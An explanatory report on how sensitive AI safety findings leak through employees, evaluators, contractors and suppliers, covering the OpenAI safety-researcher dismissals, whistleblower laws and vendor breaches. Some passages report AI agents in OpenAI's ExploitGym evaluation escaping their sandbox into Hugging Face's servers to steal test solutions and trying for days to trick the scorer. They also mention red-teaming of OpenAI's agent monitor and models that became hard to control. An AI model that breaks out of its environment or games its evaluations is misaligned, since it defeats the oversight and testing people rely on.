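# How Sensitive AI Safety Information Leaks Through the People Who Hold It

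## What sensitive AI safety information is and who comes to hold it

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) test their systems for dangers and keep some of the findings private. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, run these tests, called evaluations, on a new model (the trained program behind a chatbot) before releasing it. An evaluation can show that a model would help a user build a weapon, that its safeguards fail against certain requests, or that it broke the rules of the test. Sensitive AI safety information is any finding about an AI system's dangers, failures, safeguards or tests that could cause harm if it spread or that its owner has restricted.

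Engineers need a safety finding to fix the problem, executives need it to decide on a release, and outsiders need it to check the company's claims. Everyone who knows the finding or can readily obtain it is a holder. Any holder might leak it, which means passing it, deliberately or by accident, to someone not authorised to receive it.

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause harm. It lists about thirty types, most of them remote from AI, but a few closely fit the secrets that AI developers hold. A data hazard lies in specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard needs no details, because knowing that something is possible can be enough for a capable person to work out the rest. An attention hazard arises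 when someone points to a potent fact that was already public.

### Five kinds of information

The most serious kind is dangerous technical knowledge, such as what testers can learn from a model about making a biological weapon. In October 2026 the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio was reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 report on the risks of its models. SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval before publishing its review, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. If working details of such a weapon leaked, the public would bear the harm, possibly on a very large scale. Those details would stay sensitive for decades, even after the company released newer models.

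Information can be sensitive even if the raw facts behind it are already public. Bostrom noted that the genomes of Ebola, smallpox and the Spanish flu virus are in the public domain, but that an attacker still faces a long search among the countless ways of doing harm. A test result showing which route a model handled best would shorten that search without disclosing any new sequence.

Information about an unrepaired weakness in a safeguard usually stays sensitive for a far shorter time. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government institute that tests AI systems, found a way past the security protections of OpenAI's systems that worked about half the time. According to OpenAI, CAISI reported the weakness immediately and the company fixed it within one business day. A leak before the fix would have put the product's users at risk, but a leak a week later would have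 done little harm. SecurityWeek reported that the security firm Zenity disclosed a different flaw to OpenAI on 4 June 2026 and that it was fixed on 8 June. If nobody knows how to fix a weakness, however, information about it can stay dangerous for as long as the model is in use.

Unpublished evaluation results and incident reports are harder to classify, because one document can hold several kinds of information. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skill, OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August. Outsiders learned only then, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* recounts, that a monitoring tool had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, that on-call staff had let the evaluation continue, and that an internal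 team had seen agents reach the internet without permission a month before that. An early leak of those facts would have hurt OpenAI, which received a subpoena from the Alabama attorney general's office in the week of the report. The same investigation also covered production credentials that the agents had obtained at Hugging Face. Leaking those before anyone changed them would have hurt Hugging Face and its users. An incident report therefore loses its sensitivity in stages, because credentials become harmless once they are changed, while facts that embarrass the company stay sensitive for much longer.

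Evaluation results also leak before any official report. In November 2026, more than two dozen sources told Axios about internal tests of unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI, including tests in which the systems became difficult or at times impossible to control, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous*.

Test material loses its value once the party being tested knows it. Bostrom's spoiler hazard, the risk that early disclosure ruins a game or a film, is a mild example, and the Hugging Face break-in is a serious one. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws on its own. According to OpenAI, they inferred that Hugging Face might host the solutions and broke in to get secret information that would let them cheat. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation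 of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reported that the agents had a universal cheat for the test within four hours and then spent days trying to trick the scorer into accepting it. No employee leaked anything in this case, but one who put the answers in a source of the next model's training data would do similar damage to everyone who relies on the score. A leaked test of hacking skill makes a model look more capable than it is, but the more serious mistake comes from a leaked test of good behaviour, which makes a model look safer than it is. The secret matters until the developer replaces the test.

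Developers often cannot separate commercial secrets from safety findings. In 2025 Anthropic wrote a report on whether its models might sabotage the work they were given, and cut passages from the public version. It showed the full text to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and asked METR to judge the cuts. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists the missing material, which included details of how Anthropic filters training data, how it trains models, how one generation differs from the next, and how far its internal research had got. Anthropic cited the risk of misuse and commercial sensitivity as its reasons for the cuts, and METR accepted both.

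One cut removed Anthropic's estimate of how much more computing power, adjusted for better methods, went into its new model than into an earlier one. METR needed that figure to rule out a sudden jump in ability, but a competitor could have used it to gauge Anthropic's progress. Model designs raise the same problem on a larger scale. They are among OpenAI's most closely guarded secrets, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. They also affect whether people can read a model's reasoning and catch it misbehaving. If a design leaks, the owner loses part of its lead, which matters until competitors reach the same point on their own.

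### Dangerous to the public or embarrassing to the owner

A developer can restrict a finding because spreading it would endanger people or because it would make the developer look bad. Bostrom lists the second risk separately as an embarrassment hazard, which covers distress and reputational damage from disclosing embarrassing facts. Asking who would be worse off if a stranger read the finding helps distinguish the two. By that test, the method for an attack that still works is dangerous. A report that on-call staff saw a warning and let the test continue is embarrassing, and the public might well benefit from knowing about it.

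The owners of sensitive information are tempted to describe it as dangerous when it is embarrassing. Bostrom, who wrote at length about the harm that truth can do, warned that policies to restrict information have often served special interests, and that outsiders have reason to be sceptical when insiders insist on secrecy. He also cited evidence in favour of secrecy. After the committee that sets US interest rates began publishing detailed transcripts of its meetings, researchers found that members voiced less dissent and that the quality of debate seemed to fall. Engineers who expect their incident notes to appear in a newspaper may likewise write vaguer ones. This is a fair reason to keep a first draft private, but a weak reason to keep the conclusions private permanently.

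Outsiders cannot tell from a blacked-out paragraph why it was redacted, but a trusted reader of the full text can help. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI's premises investigating the Hugging Face incident. METR opened its report (2026) by stating that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions. Anthropic's agreement with METR goes a little further. According to Reuters, Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto findings on risk, and METR may publicly question a redaction without revealing what it hides. Both arrangements raise public confidence by giving more people access to the sensitive information.

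### One finding and its holders

Suppose a five-person evaluation team at an AI developer finds a serious weakness in an unreleased model. The weakness would be dangerous if malicious people learned of it, and nobody yet knows how to fix it.

The five team members need the finding because they have to reproduce it, learn how widely it applies and test any fix. They also have the transcripts, the failed attempts and the exact steps. In CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, OpenAI similarly describes its own safety teams as privy to internal insights that require deep trust.

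Two managers hear about the problem next. They can move engineers onto the repair and stop a test that is still running. The OpenAI staff who saw the alert on 27 June had to decide whether to stop one, and the company later admitted that some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner.

Then the finding goes to three executives, who decide whether to release the model, delay it or halt work on it. Company policy may limit their choice. In its Preparedness Framework, a voluntary safety policy, OpenAI pledged to halt further development of any model that reaches the "Critical" level of danger until it has specified adequate safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*). Executives can keep such a pledge only if the testers tell them about the result that triggers it.

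Four directors on the board's safety committee also learn of the weakness, because the executives have a product to sell as well. The directors need to know enough to challenge a decision to release, but probably not the steps of the attack. OpenAI told Nolan that its Safety and Security Committee was overseeing the review of the Hugging Face breach, along with outside advisers.

The company now hires a testing contractor to find out whether the weakness shows up under conditions its own team has not tried, and the contractor assigns two engineers. The engineers need the exact steps and little else. Contractors can also discover problems themselves. On 29 July 2026, Irregular, a firm that runs cybersecurity evaluations, notified OpenAI of an incident involving OpenAI's models during one of its tests.

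An outside evaluator, with three researchers on the case, judges whether the developer's safety claims hold up and aims to publish its judgement. It needs evidence that the public does not get. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn that outside evaluators often receive limited access, limited information and little time, which can make their work less rigorous. For its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR received five passages that were missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. The Decoder reported that METR also wants developers to log incidents in which agents misbehave and to let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the investigation.

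An evaluator that holds this much sensitive information has to control how its own staff handle it. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, refers to each unreleased model by an animal codename, and lets only the researchers on an evaluation see the model's outputs. Its work also produces new sensitive information. In October 2026, METR announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and had found several new vulnerabilities.

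The last people to get the information are two officials in a government office. Other companies' models may have the same weakness, and a government can warn those companies or, if it has the legal power, order a product off the market. The office may also have technical skill of its own. For example, on 28 July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute detected unusual data transfers during its tests of OpenAI's models, contained the activity within about an hour and shared the details with OpenAI.

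Officials can also act on a finding in ways its owner thinks are wrong. On 12 June 2026, the US government put export controls on two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone, and access did not return until 1 July, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). In a statement that the software developer Simon Willison (2026) quoted on his blog, Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a possible narrow way around the safeguards, and that other companies' models could already do what the report on it showed. If Anthropic was right, the report was of little use to an attacker, and the harm to users who lost access did not depend on any leak.

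Five people held the finding at first, and twenty-one hold it now, each with a reason to know. Each addition could change the risk of a leak. The two officials, for example, might raise it by telling someone or losing a laptop. They might make no practical difference if one of the other nineteen was going to talk anyway. Or they might lower it by bringing help that speeds the repair, after which little is left worth leaking. The same question applies to the directors, the contractor's engineers and everyone else on the list.

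## Leaks, authorised disclosure and whistleblowing

Anyone judging whether a 22nd holder would raise the risk of a leak must first know which events count as leaks. A leak occurs when a holder passes restricted information to someone who has no authority to have it. An engineer who sends an attack transcript to the wrong address has leaked it, just like one who sends it to a reporter.

In a theft, an outsider takes the information and no holder passes it on. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* mentions the arrest of a man accused of bugging a meeting room where OpenAI staff discussed sensitive matters. If the accusation is true, the information got out without anyone in the room leaking it. Accidental exposure puts restricted information within reach of unauthorised people, who may never look at it. A folder of test answers left on a public server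 for an hour is an exposure, and it becomes a leak only if an outsider opens it.

Disclosure is usually authorised, meaning that the owner of the information or the law allows the recipient to have it. Nearly all the disclosures in the example of the twenty-one holders were authorised.

Whistleblowing means disclosing suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone who can act on it. The disclosure may be authorised, so a whistleblower is not necessarily leaking. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes an example from a letter that twenty Democratic members of the US House of Representatives wrote to OpenAI in October 2026. Citing The New York Times, the members wrote that months before the Hugging Face breach, two employees had told executives that the company was not monitoring its latest models closely enough during tests. The executives answered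 that the release schedule required quick testing. The employees' disclosure was whistleblowing but not a leak, because the executives were entitled to the information.

The owner's rules and the law sometimes differ on who is entitled to know. Suppose one of the five testers in the example learns that the executives plan to release the model with its weakness unrepaired. She sends the test report to California's attorney general without asking anyone. Company policy forbids this, so the security team records a leak. But California law may well protect her, and if it does, the same act is also an authorised disclosure, because legal permission is enough. If she sends the report to a newspaper instead, she is still a whistleblower, but that protection does not apply.

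### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had parted ways with three safety researchers. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation, and Jasmine Wang was a program manager on the safety team.

On 1 September the news site The Information claimed that a new technique made Astra, OpenAI's latest model, more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. Within weeks, OpenAI opened an investigation into the leak. According to The Wall Street Journal, security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had turned on disappearing messages in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Greenblatt was then chief scientist at Redwood Research, and METR had contracted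 him to help analyse the Hugging Face logs. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies being the source. A week after the phone checks, OpenAI fired all three researchers in simultaneous meetings.

OpenAI says the three researchers mishandled sensitive information. In its first statement, which the newsletter thezvi quoted, the company cited violations of its policies on "accessing and handling" such information. After the researchers published a letter in their defence, it said its investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). OpenAI also told NPR that the three had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI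 employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The company denies ever firing anyone for raising concerns and says it forgives good-faith mistakes.

The researchers dispute nearly all of this. Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally, without details, that it had fired him for the way he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni says the company told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. All three say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI and never received a written explanation of what they had allegedly mishandled. In their letter to the company's safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny that they were the source for The Information. They also wrote that they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives,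 according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. Korbak believes he was actually fired because he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

OpenAI suspected that someone had passed on the internal designs of its models, but it has not said publicly whether its investigation confirmed this. Nobody disputes that Korbak and Greenblatt exchanged messages on Signal. Disappearing messages leave little to check, so it is hard for OpenAI to prove that a secret was passed or for the researchers to prove that none was. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley. OpenAI says that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

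The hardest part is judging whether the recipient is authorised, because that depends on the subject as well as the person and can change from one message to the next in the same chat. Greenblatt was allowed to analyse logs of the Hugging Face incident. Balesni says he also had permission to discuss with Greenblatt a proposal for keeping models' reasoning visible, and that he removed company secrets from the document before sharing it. Neither permission would obviously have extended to the design of Astra, and OpenAI says that Mia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing the company's intellectual property.

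Korbak also told The Wall Street Journal that the company accused him of using "unsanctioned channels". Using an unapproved app to send information to someone authorised to have it breaks a handling rule but is not a leak. OpenAI's stated charge would cover such a breach, so the researchers' claim that they leaked nothing and the company's claim that they broke its policies could both be true. Whether that breach would justify dismissal depends on facts that OpenAI has kept private.

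Wang says OpenAI told her that it had fired her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting and never removed it, although she had asked it to almost a year earlier. She says she opened a sensitive message by mistake in September, reported it immediately and told nobody what was in it. A company spokeswoman said OpenAI had no problem with the access itself. If Wang's account is complete, the company exposed the email to her and she leaked nothing. Even so, while she had access she was a holder of everything in the inbox, whether or not anyone at OpenAI still thought of her as one.

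OpenAI has not published the findings of its investigation and says it generally keeps individual employment matters private. The public does not know which information the company believes the three mishandled, who received it, which rules they broke or what evidence supports the charge. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reported that the company alleged a pattern of misconduct without disclosing the specific reasons. In a commentary otherwise critical of OpenAI, thezvi conceded that an employer may have legal and ethical reasons not to describe a former employee's conduct. No source for the article in The Information has been publicly confirmed either.

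Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who led the group of House Democrats, put several of these questions to OpenAI on 29 October. The lawmakers asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it was a fireable offence. They wanted answers by 13 November. They also asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information.

The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that the company signed agreements with METR and three other outside assessors on 16 November, but argues that the terms fell short of the access Altman had promised in September. The agreements show that OpenAI did not cut METR off, but they don't show why it fired the people who had worked with METR. California's attorney general also sued OpenAI that week. According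 to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*, the case was about the company's failure to contain experimental AI systems, not the dismissals.

### An earlier dismissal over a shared document

OpenAI had already fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks in April 2024. Aschenbrenner worked on the team responsible for controlling future AI systems far more capable than people. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* noted at the time that it was unclear what information the company accused them of leaking.

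Aschenbrenner later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had shared a brainstorming document about safety with three outside researchers for feedback, after removing anything sensitive, and that this was normal practice at the company. He said that when he asked what was confidential in it, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028. He considered the leak a pretext for firing him and believed the real cause was a memo he had sent to the board criticising the company's security. OpenAI told The New York Times in July 2024 that the concerns he had raised did not lead to his departure.

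Aschenbrenner agrees that he shared a document with outsiders, so his dispute with OpenAI is mainly about whether the contents were restricted. The dispute is easier to argue about in public than the 2026 case because he could name the document and the line that OpenAI objected to. His case also shows the weakness of letting a holder decide alone what is harmless, since an employee who removes the technical details may leave in a date that a competitor would find useful. An employer who wants to be rid of a critic, however, can find a sensitive line in almost any document.

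### Whom the law lets employees tell

Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report lawbreaking, which leaves a gap in a new field where many dangerous things are legal. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how one of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, not because a law required it to.

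The **Defend Trade Secrets Act**, a US federal law of 2016, lets companies sue over stolen trade secrets but gives whistleblowers immunity. Nobody can be held liable under federal or state trade secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a lawyer or a federal, state or local government official, if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers secrets disclosed in court documents filed under seal. Employers must mention the immunity in their confidentiality contracts, or they lose the right to extra damages and legal fees if they later sue the employee.

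The immunity has two large limits for AI safety. A tester who finds a dangerous weakness that breaks no law has no violation to report. And although the Act blocks a trade secrets lawsuit, it does not stop an employer from firing the person who made the report.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, narrows both gaps. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A protected employee may report concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated the Act or that its activities, even if legal, pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The Act defines a catastrophic risk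 as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon or a model that escapes its developer's control.

A developer may not punish someone for making such a report or sign contracts that prevent it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, which may affect how many people turn to outsiders instead. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the developer has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired the person anyway. This addresses a problem that Sayidali and colleagues raise, that outsiders can rarely prove the real reason for a dismissal. Their example is a senior OpenAI safety executive whom the company fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objections to a product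 launch. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies.

SB 53 protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. This would cover the five testers in the example, but not the contractor's two engineers, who work for someone else, or an office assistant who happened to see the report.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 and tried to fast-track it in late September 2026, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report a security flaw that might let outsiders steal AI technology, a violation of federal law, or a company's failure to respond properly to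 a specific danger to public safety. As introduced, it would cover reports to regulators, law enforcement, the attorney general or Congress, and to supervisors and colleagues able to act.

Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 has to start again. Democrats will control both houses in the next Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes plans for a separate AI bill that would override only less strict state laws, which matters to anyone relying on SB 53.

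The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive protects people who learn of certain breaches of EU law through their work, including contractors, job applicants and former staff. The AI Act extends that protection to breaches of the Act itself from 2 August 2026. People can report through an internal channel or go directly to a public authority. For the most capable general-purpose models, that authority is the European Commission's AI Office, which runs an online tool for anonymous reports. Whistleblowers may disclose a trade secret if they have reasonable grounds to believe this is necessary to reveal the breach.

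The directive protects only reports of breaches, but many safety failures count as breaches because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. The EU also goes further than the American laws by letting a person go public if the authorities fail to act in time, usually within three months, or if there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest.

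The table applies each law to five people an employee might want to tell. "Not listed" means that the law gives no specific protection for telling that person, though the employer may still allow it.

| Recipient | Defend Trade Secrets Act | SB 53 | Federal bill, if passed | EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The employee's own lawyer | Yes, about a suspected violation of law | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
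| A manager or colleague able to act | Not listed | Yes | Yes | Yes, through the internal channel |
| A public authority | Yes, in confidence | Yes, the state attorney general or a federal authority | Yes | Yes |
| An outside evaluator such as METR | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| A journalist | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Only where the rules allow going public |

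The gap at outside evaluators matters in the OpenAI case because METR is neither a government office nor anybody's lawyer, so an employee who talks to its staff depends almost entirely on the employer's permission. Korbak's assignment authorised any conversations that stayed within it, but SB 53 would not have protected any that went beyond it, however good his reasons. SB 53 could cover the warnings he says he gave inside the company if he had reasonable cause to see a danger of the kind it describes. A court would then have to decide whether those warnings contributed to his dismissal. The same conduct could therefore lead to opposite legal results, depending on which of the two accounts of OpenAI's motive is true.

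### What an unclear boundary does to careful employees

Korbak and colleagues wrote that if last month's normal conduct is now grounds for dismissal, everyone at OpenAI is "left guessing where the line is". Even a small risk of guessing wrong can add up. Suppose a tester thinks that each conversation with an outside evaluator carries a 2% chance of losing her job, because she might misjudge what she may mention. If she has forty such conversations in a year, and the risks are independent, her chance of dismissal is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%. She bears this risk for conversations that benefit the public, so she has good reason to avoid even those her employer would have welcomed.

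A vague line between authorised disclosure and leaking does little to deter someone who has already decided to give a document to a reporter, because he knows he is breaking the rules wherever the line is. It is therefore likely to prevent more authorised disclosures than leaks. It also means an evaluator cannot tell whether a silent engineer has nothing to report or is afraid to speak.

The evidence that this happened at OpenAI comes mostly from the people it fired. Korbak told The Wall Street Journal that former colleagues had said they were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. OpenAI's research leaders replied that many of its researchers work productively with outside safety organisations and that critical debate goes on every day. Nobody has published a count of such contacts before and after October. Some people were still willing to talk to the press in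 November, when more than two dozen sources told Axios about internal tests at OpenAI and Anthropic. That fits the argument that a vague rule does little to stop such conversations, but hardly proves it, because some of the sources worked at a company that had fired nobody in this dispute.

Leaving a boundary a little vague has some merit. An employee who knows exactly which facts are forbidden can share everything around them, and a competitor may be able to work out the rest. A reader can also learn what to look for from a long list of forbidden subjects. But a company can address these risks by giving staff someone to ask before they share a doubtful detail, rather than leaving them to find out afterwards whether it was allowed.

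In October 2026, Anthropic adopted a rule that employees should share information with METR's staff, except in certain categories such as the designs of its models. OpenAI's November agreement with Apollo Research, another of its four outside assessors, bars Apollo from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This makes it less likely that something an engineer lets slip in a meeting will appear in a public report. Neither arrangement removes the need for a rule about the conversation itself. The three researchers asked OpenAI for one in their letter, so that employees would know how they may work with outside safety organisations.

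## Counting the holders: staff, contractors and vendors

A rule about conversations helps only people who realise they hold a secret. Jasmine Wang still had access to the OpenAI executive's inbox, but a list of the people who knew what was in the emails would have left her out until the day she opened one. The list of twenty-one holders in the earlier example has the same fault, because it includes only people who were told the secret.

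Besides the people who know the secret, a developer can count everyone who could look it up, including many who never have. An even wider count includes points of entry, the accounts and suppliers that would expose the secret if an intruder took them over. For example, a technician at the firm that hosts the developer's email may never have heard of the weakness, so she is not a holder, but a thief with her password might be able to read about it.

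The counts matter because secrets get out in different ways. Only someone who knows a secret can let it slip in conversation. Someone with access can go looking for it, out of curiosity or for money. An intruder can also take over the account of a user who has done nothing wrong, which is theft rather than a leak.

### One patient's chart and one safety finding

Hospitals faced this problem decades before AI companies did. Anesi (2012), in *The “Decrepit Concept” of Confidentiality, 30 Years Later*, recounts a case from a 1982 essay by the Chicago physician and ethicist Mark Siegler. As many as 100 hospital staff and students had a professional reason to read the chart of a patient who had come in for a routine gallbladder operation. The patient felt that the hospital had broken his confidence, even though all of them were entitled to read it.

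In *Chapter 6*, a set of class notes on Siegler's essay, Berkich writes that a patient's case once involved only two or three professionals, but that up to a hundred people in a hospital might now know the facts of a case. Siegler's hundred is probably closer to the number who could look the facts up than the number who know them, because someone with a reason to open a chart may not have read and remembered it. An auditor may open it to check one line, and a student may never open it.

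Electronic records have pushed that count much higher. At the hospital surveyed in *Continuance compliance of privacy policy of electronic medical records*, about 2,800 health professionals and 100 administrators, out of 3,511 employees, had permission to open electronic records. If each of them could open any chart, the number who could look up one patient would be 29 times Siegler's upper figure. Anesi notes that a reader no longer has to be on the ward with the paper chart, but that the hospital can also track far more easily who has opened a record.

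An electronic chart also has more points of entry than the 1982 chart, which a thief could steal only by getting hold of the paper. A thief can now try any of 2,900 passwords or attack the company that supplies the software.

The same exercise works for the five-person team that found a weakness in an unreleased model. Suppose the testers saved their report in a folder that all 60 members of the developer's safety department can open, including the testers and their two managers. The three executives each have an assistant who reads their email, and ten IT administrators can open any mailbox or folder. The contractor keeps its copy on a drive that 12 employees can open, and the government office keeps its copy on one that eight can open. Only the directors and the outside evaluator's researchers have copies that nobody else in their organisation can open. Each organisation also stores its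 files and messages with outside suppliers.

| Group | People who know | People who could look it up | Suppliers with a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's staff | 10 | 76 | 4 |
| Directors | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Testing contractor | 2 | 12 | 3 |
| Outside evaluator | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Government office | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Total | 21 | 103 | 12 |

If each of the 103 people and 12 suppliers has one account, there are 115 points of entry. The true number is higher, because every supplier has employees and suppliers of its own, and the developer cannot easily find out who they are.

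The number of people who know the finding and the number who could look it up can also change separately. If the developer keeps the finding from its four directors, the number who could look it up falls only from 103 to 99. If it moves the report to a folder that only the testers and their managers can open, that number falls to 50, but everyone who knew the finding still knows it.

A well-meaning holder can add a supplier without telling anyone. Samsung employees reportedly put sensitive company data into ChatGPT at least three times, according to Quartz's *The many ways AI has been used to spill secrets*. One wanted help with faulty source code, another wanted to fix broken equipment, and a third submitted an entire meeting to get minutes. Each gave OpenAI a copy of something Samsung considered confidential. A tester who asks an outside chatbot to summarise her failed attacks would likewise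 give the chatbot's provider a copy of her employer's confidential information.

### From LiteLLM to Claude Mythos Preview

A series of intrusions in 2026 shows how long a chain of suppliers can get. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* traces the intrusions to LiteLLM, an open-source tool that connects other programs to AI models. A group called TeamPCP compromised the tool, and a second group, Lapsus$, used that compromise to break into Mercor, which recruits people to give the feedback that developers use to train their models.

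The intruders allegedly took about four terabytes of data from Mercor. Much of the concern was about its recruits' personal details, but Mercor also handles data for AI developers, and Meta paused its contracts with the company. A single breach at a supplier can expose all the developers it serves, however carefully each manages its own staff.

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release. It gave access to more than 40 technology firms and other institutions, according to Tech Brew (2026), so that they could use the model for defence. Mythos is a system rather than a finding about one, but its users can discover what it can do.

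Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access on the day of the announcement and had used the model regularly since. Bloomberg relied on one unnamed person and documents its reporters had seen. Citing Bloomberg's account, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) adds that one member of the group worked for a contractor to Anthropic, and that the group also used information hackers had obtained from Mercor about Anthropic's past practices. The group had reportedly not used Mythos for cyberattacks, but it still had access when Bloomberg published.

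In a statement to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*, Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through one of its third-party vendor environments, meaning systems that an outside supplier runs. It said it had detected no compromise of its own systems. It did not confirm that anyone had gained access or that there was a connection with Mercor, so the link between the Mercor breach and Mythos rests on Bloomberg's reporting.

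If Bloomberg is right, LiteLLM's maintainers affected who could use Mythos, although no list of people with access to it would have included them. The contractor would have been on some kind of list, because that person had permission to use part of Anthropic's systems. Bloomberg reports that the group relied on both that permission and the stolen information, so the case does not show what a supplier's failure can do without help from an insider.

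David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Fortune that thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access to Mythos, and that a leak was "bound to happen" as Anthropic added more. His estimate may well be right, since one admitted company can have hundreds of security engineers. But the reported way in was a vendor's system, on the first day. None of those thousands had to do anything wrong for the leak to happen, and a shorter list of companies would not obviously have prevented it.

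Suppliers can also expose a client's material without anybody breaking in. Surge AI, a firm whose workers help train chatbots, kept a spreadsheet about its work on Claude in a public Google Drive folder. The spreadsheet listed more than 120 websites that workers could use and more than 50 that they had to avoid, according to Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites*. It stayed public until Business Insider pointed it out. Tom's Guide also mentions a similar leak at Scale AI, another large firm in the same business, which left client documents publicly readable in 2025.

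A list of websites is more embarrassing than dangerous, but Anthropic said it had not known this one existed, because its vendor had reportedly created it independently. That is more worrying, because a developer can't ask who is able to open a document it doesn't know about. If the contractor in the example writes its own summary of the attack and saves it in a folder like Surge's, anyone on the internet will be able to read the method, but the developer will still count only 103 holders.

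### Exposures that needed no disloyal person

AI companies have made the same kind of mistake themselves. The public first learned that Mythos existed because Fortune found details about it in a publicly accessible database, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. In 2026, a packaging error exposed some of Anthropic's source code. Neither leak required a disloyal employee, so background checks on all staff would not have prevented them.

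In 2023 an intruder got into an online forum where OpenAI's employees discussed upcoming technology, and took details of the company's AI designs. Digital Trends' *OpenAI never disclosed that hackers cracked its internal messaging system*, relaying a New York Times report, says the intruder did not reach the systems that held the models' code and users' data. OpenAI believed the intruder was acting alone and had no ties to a foreign government.

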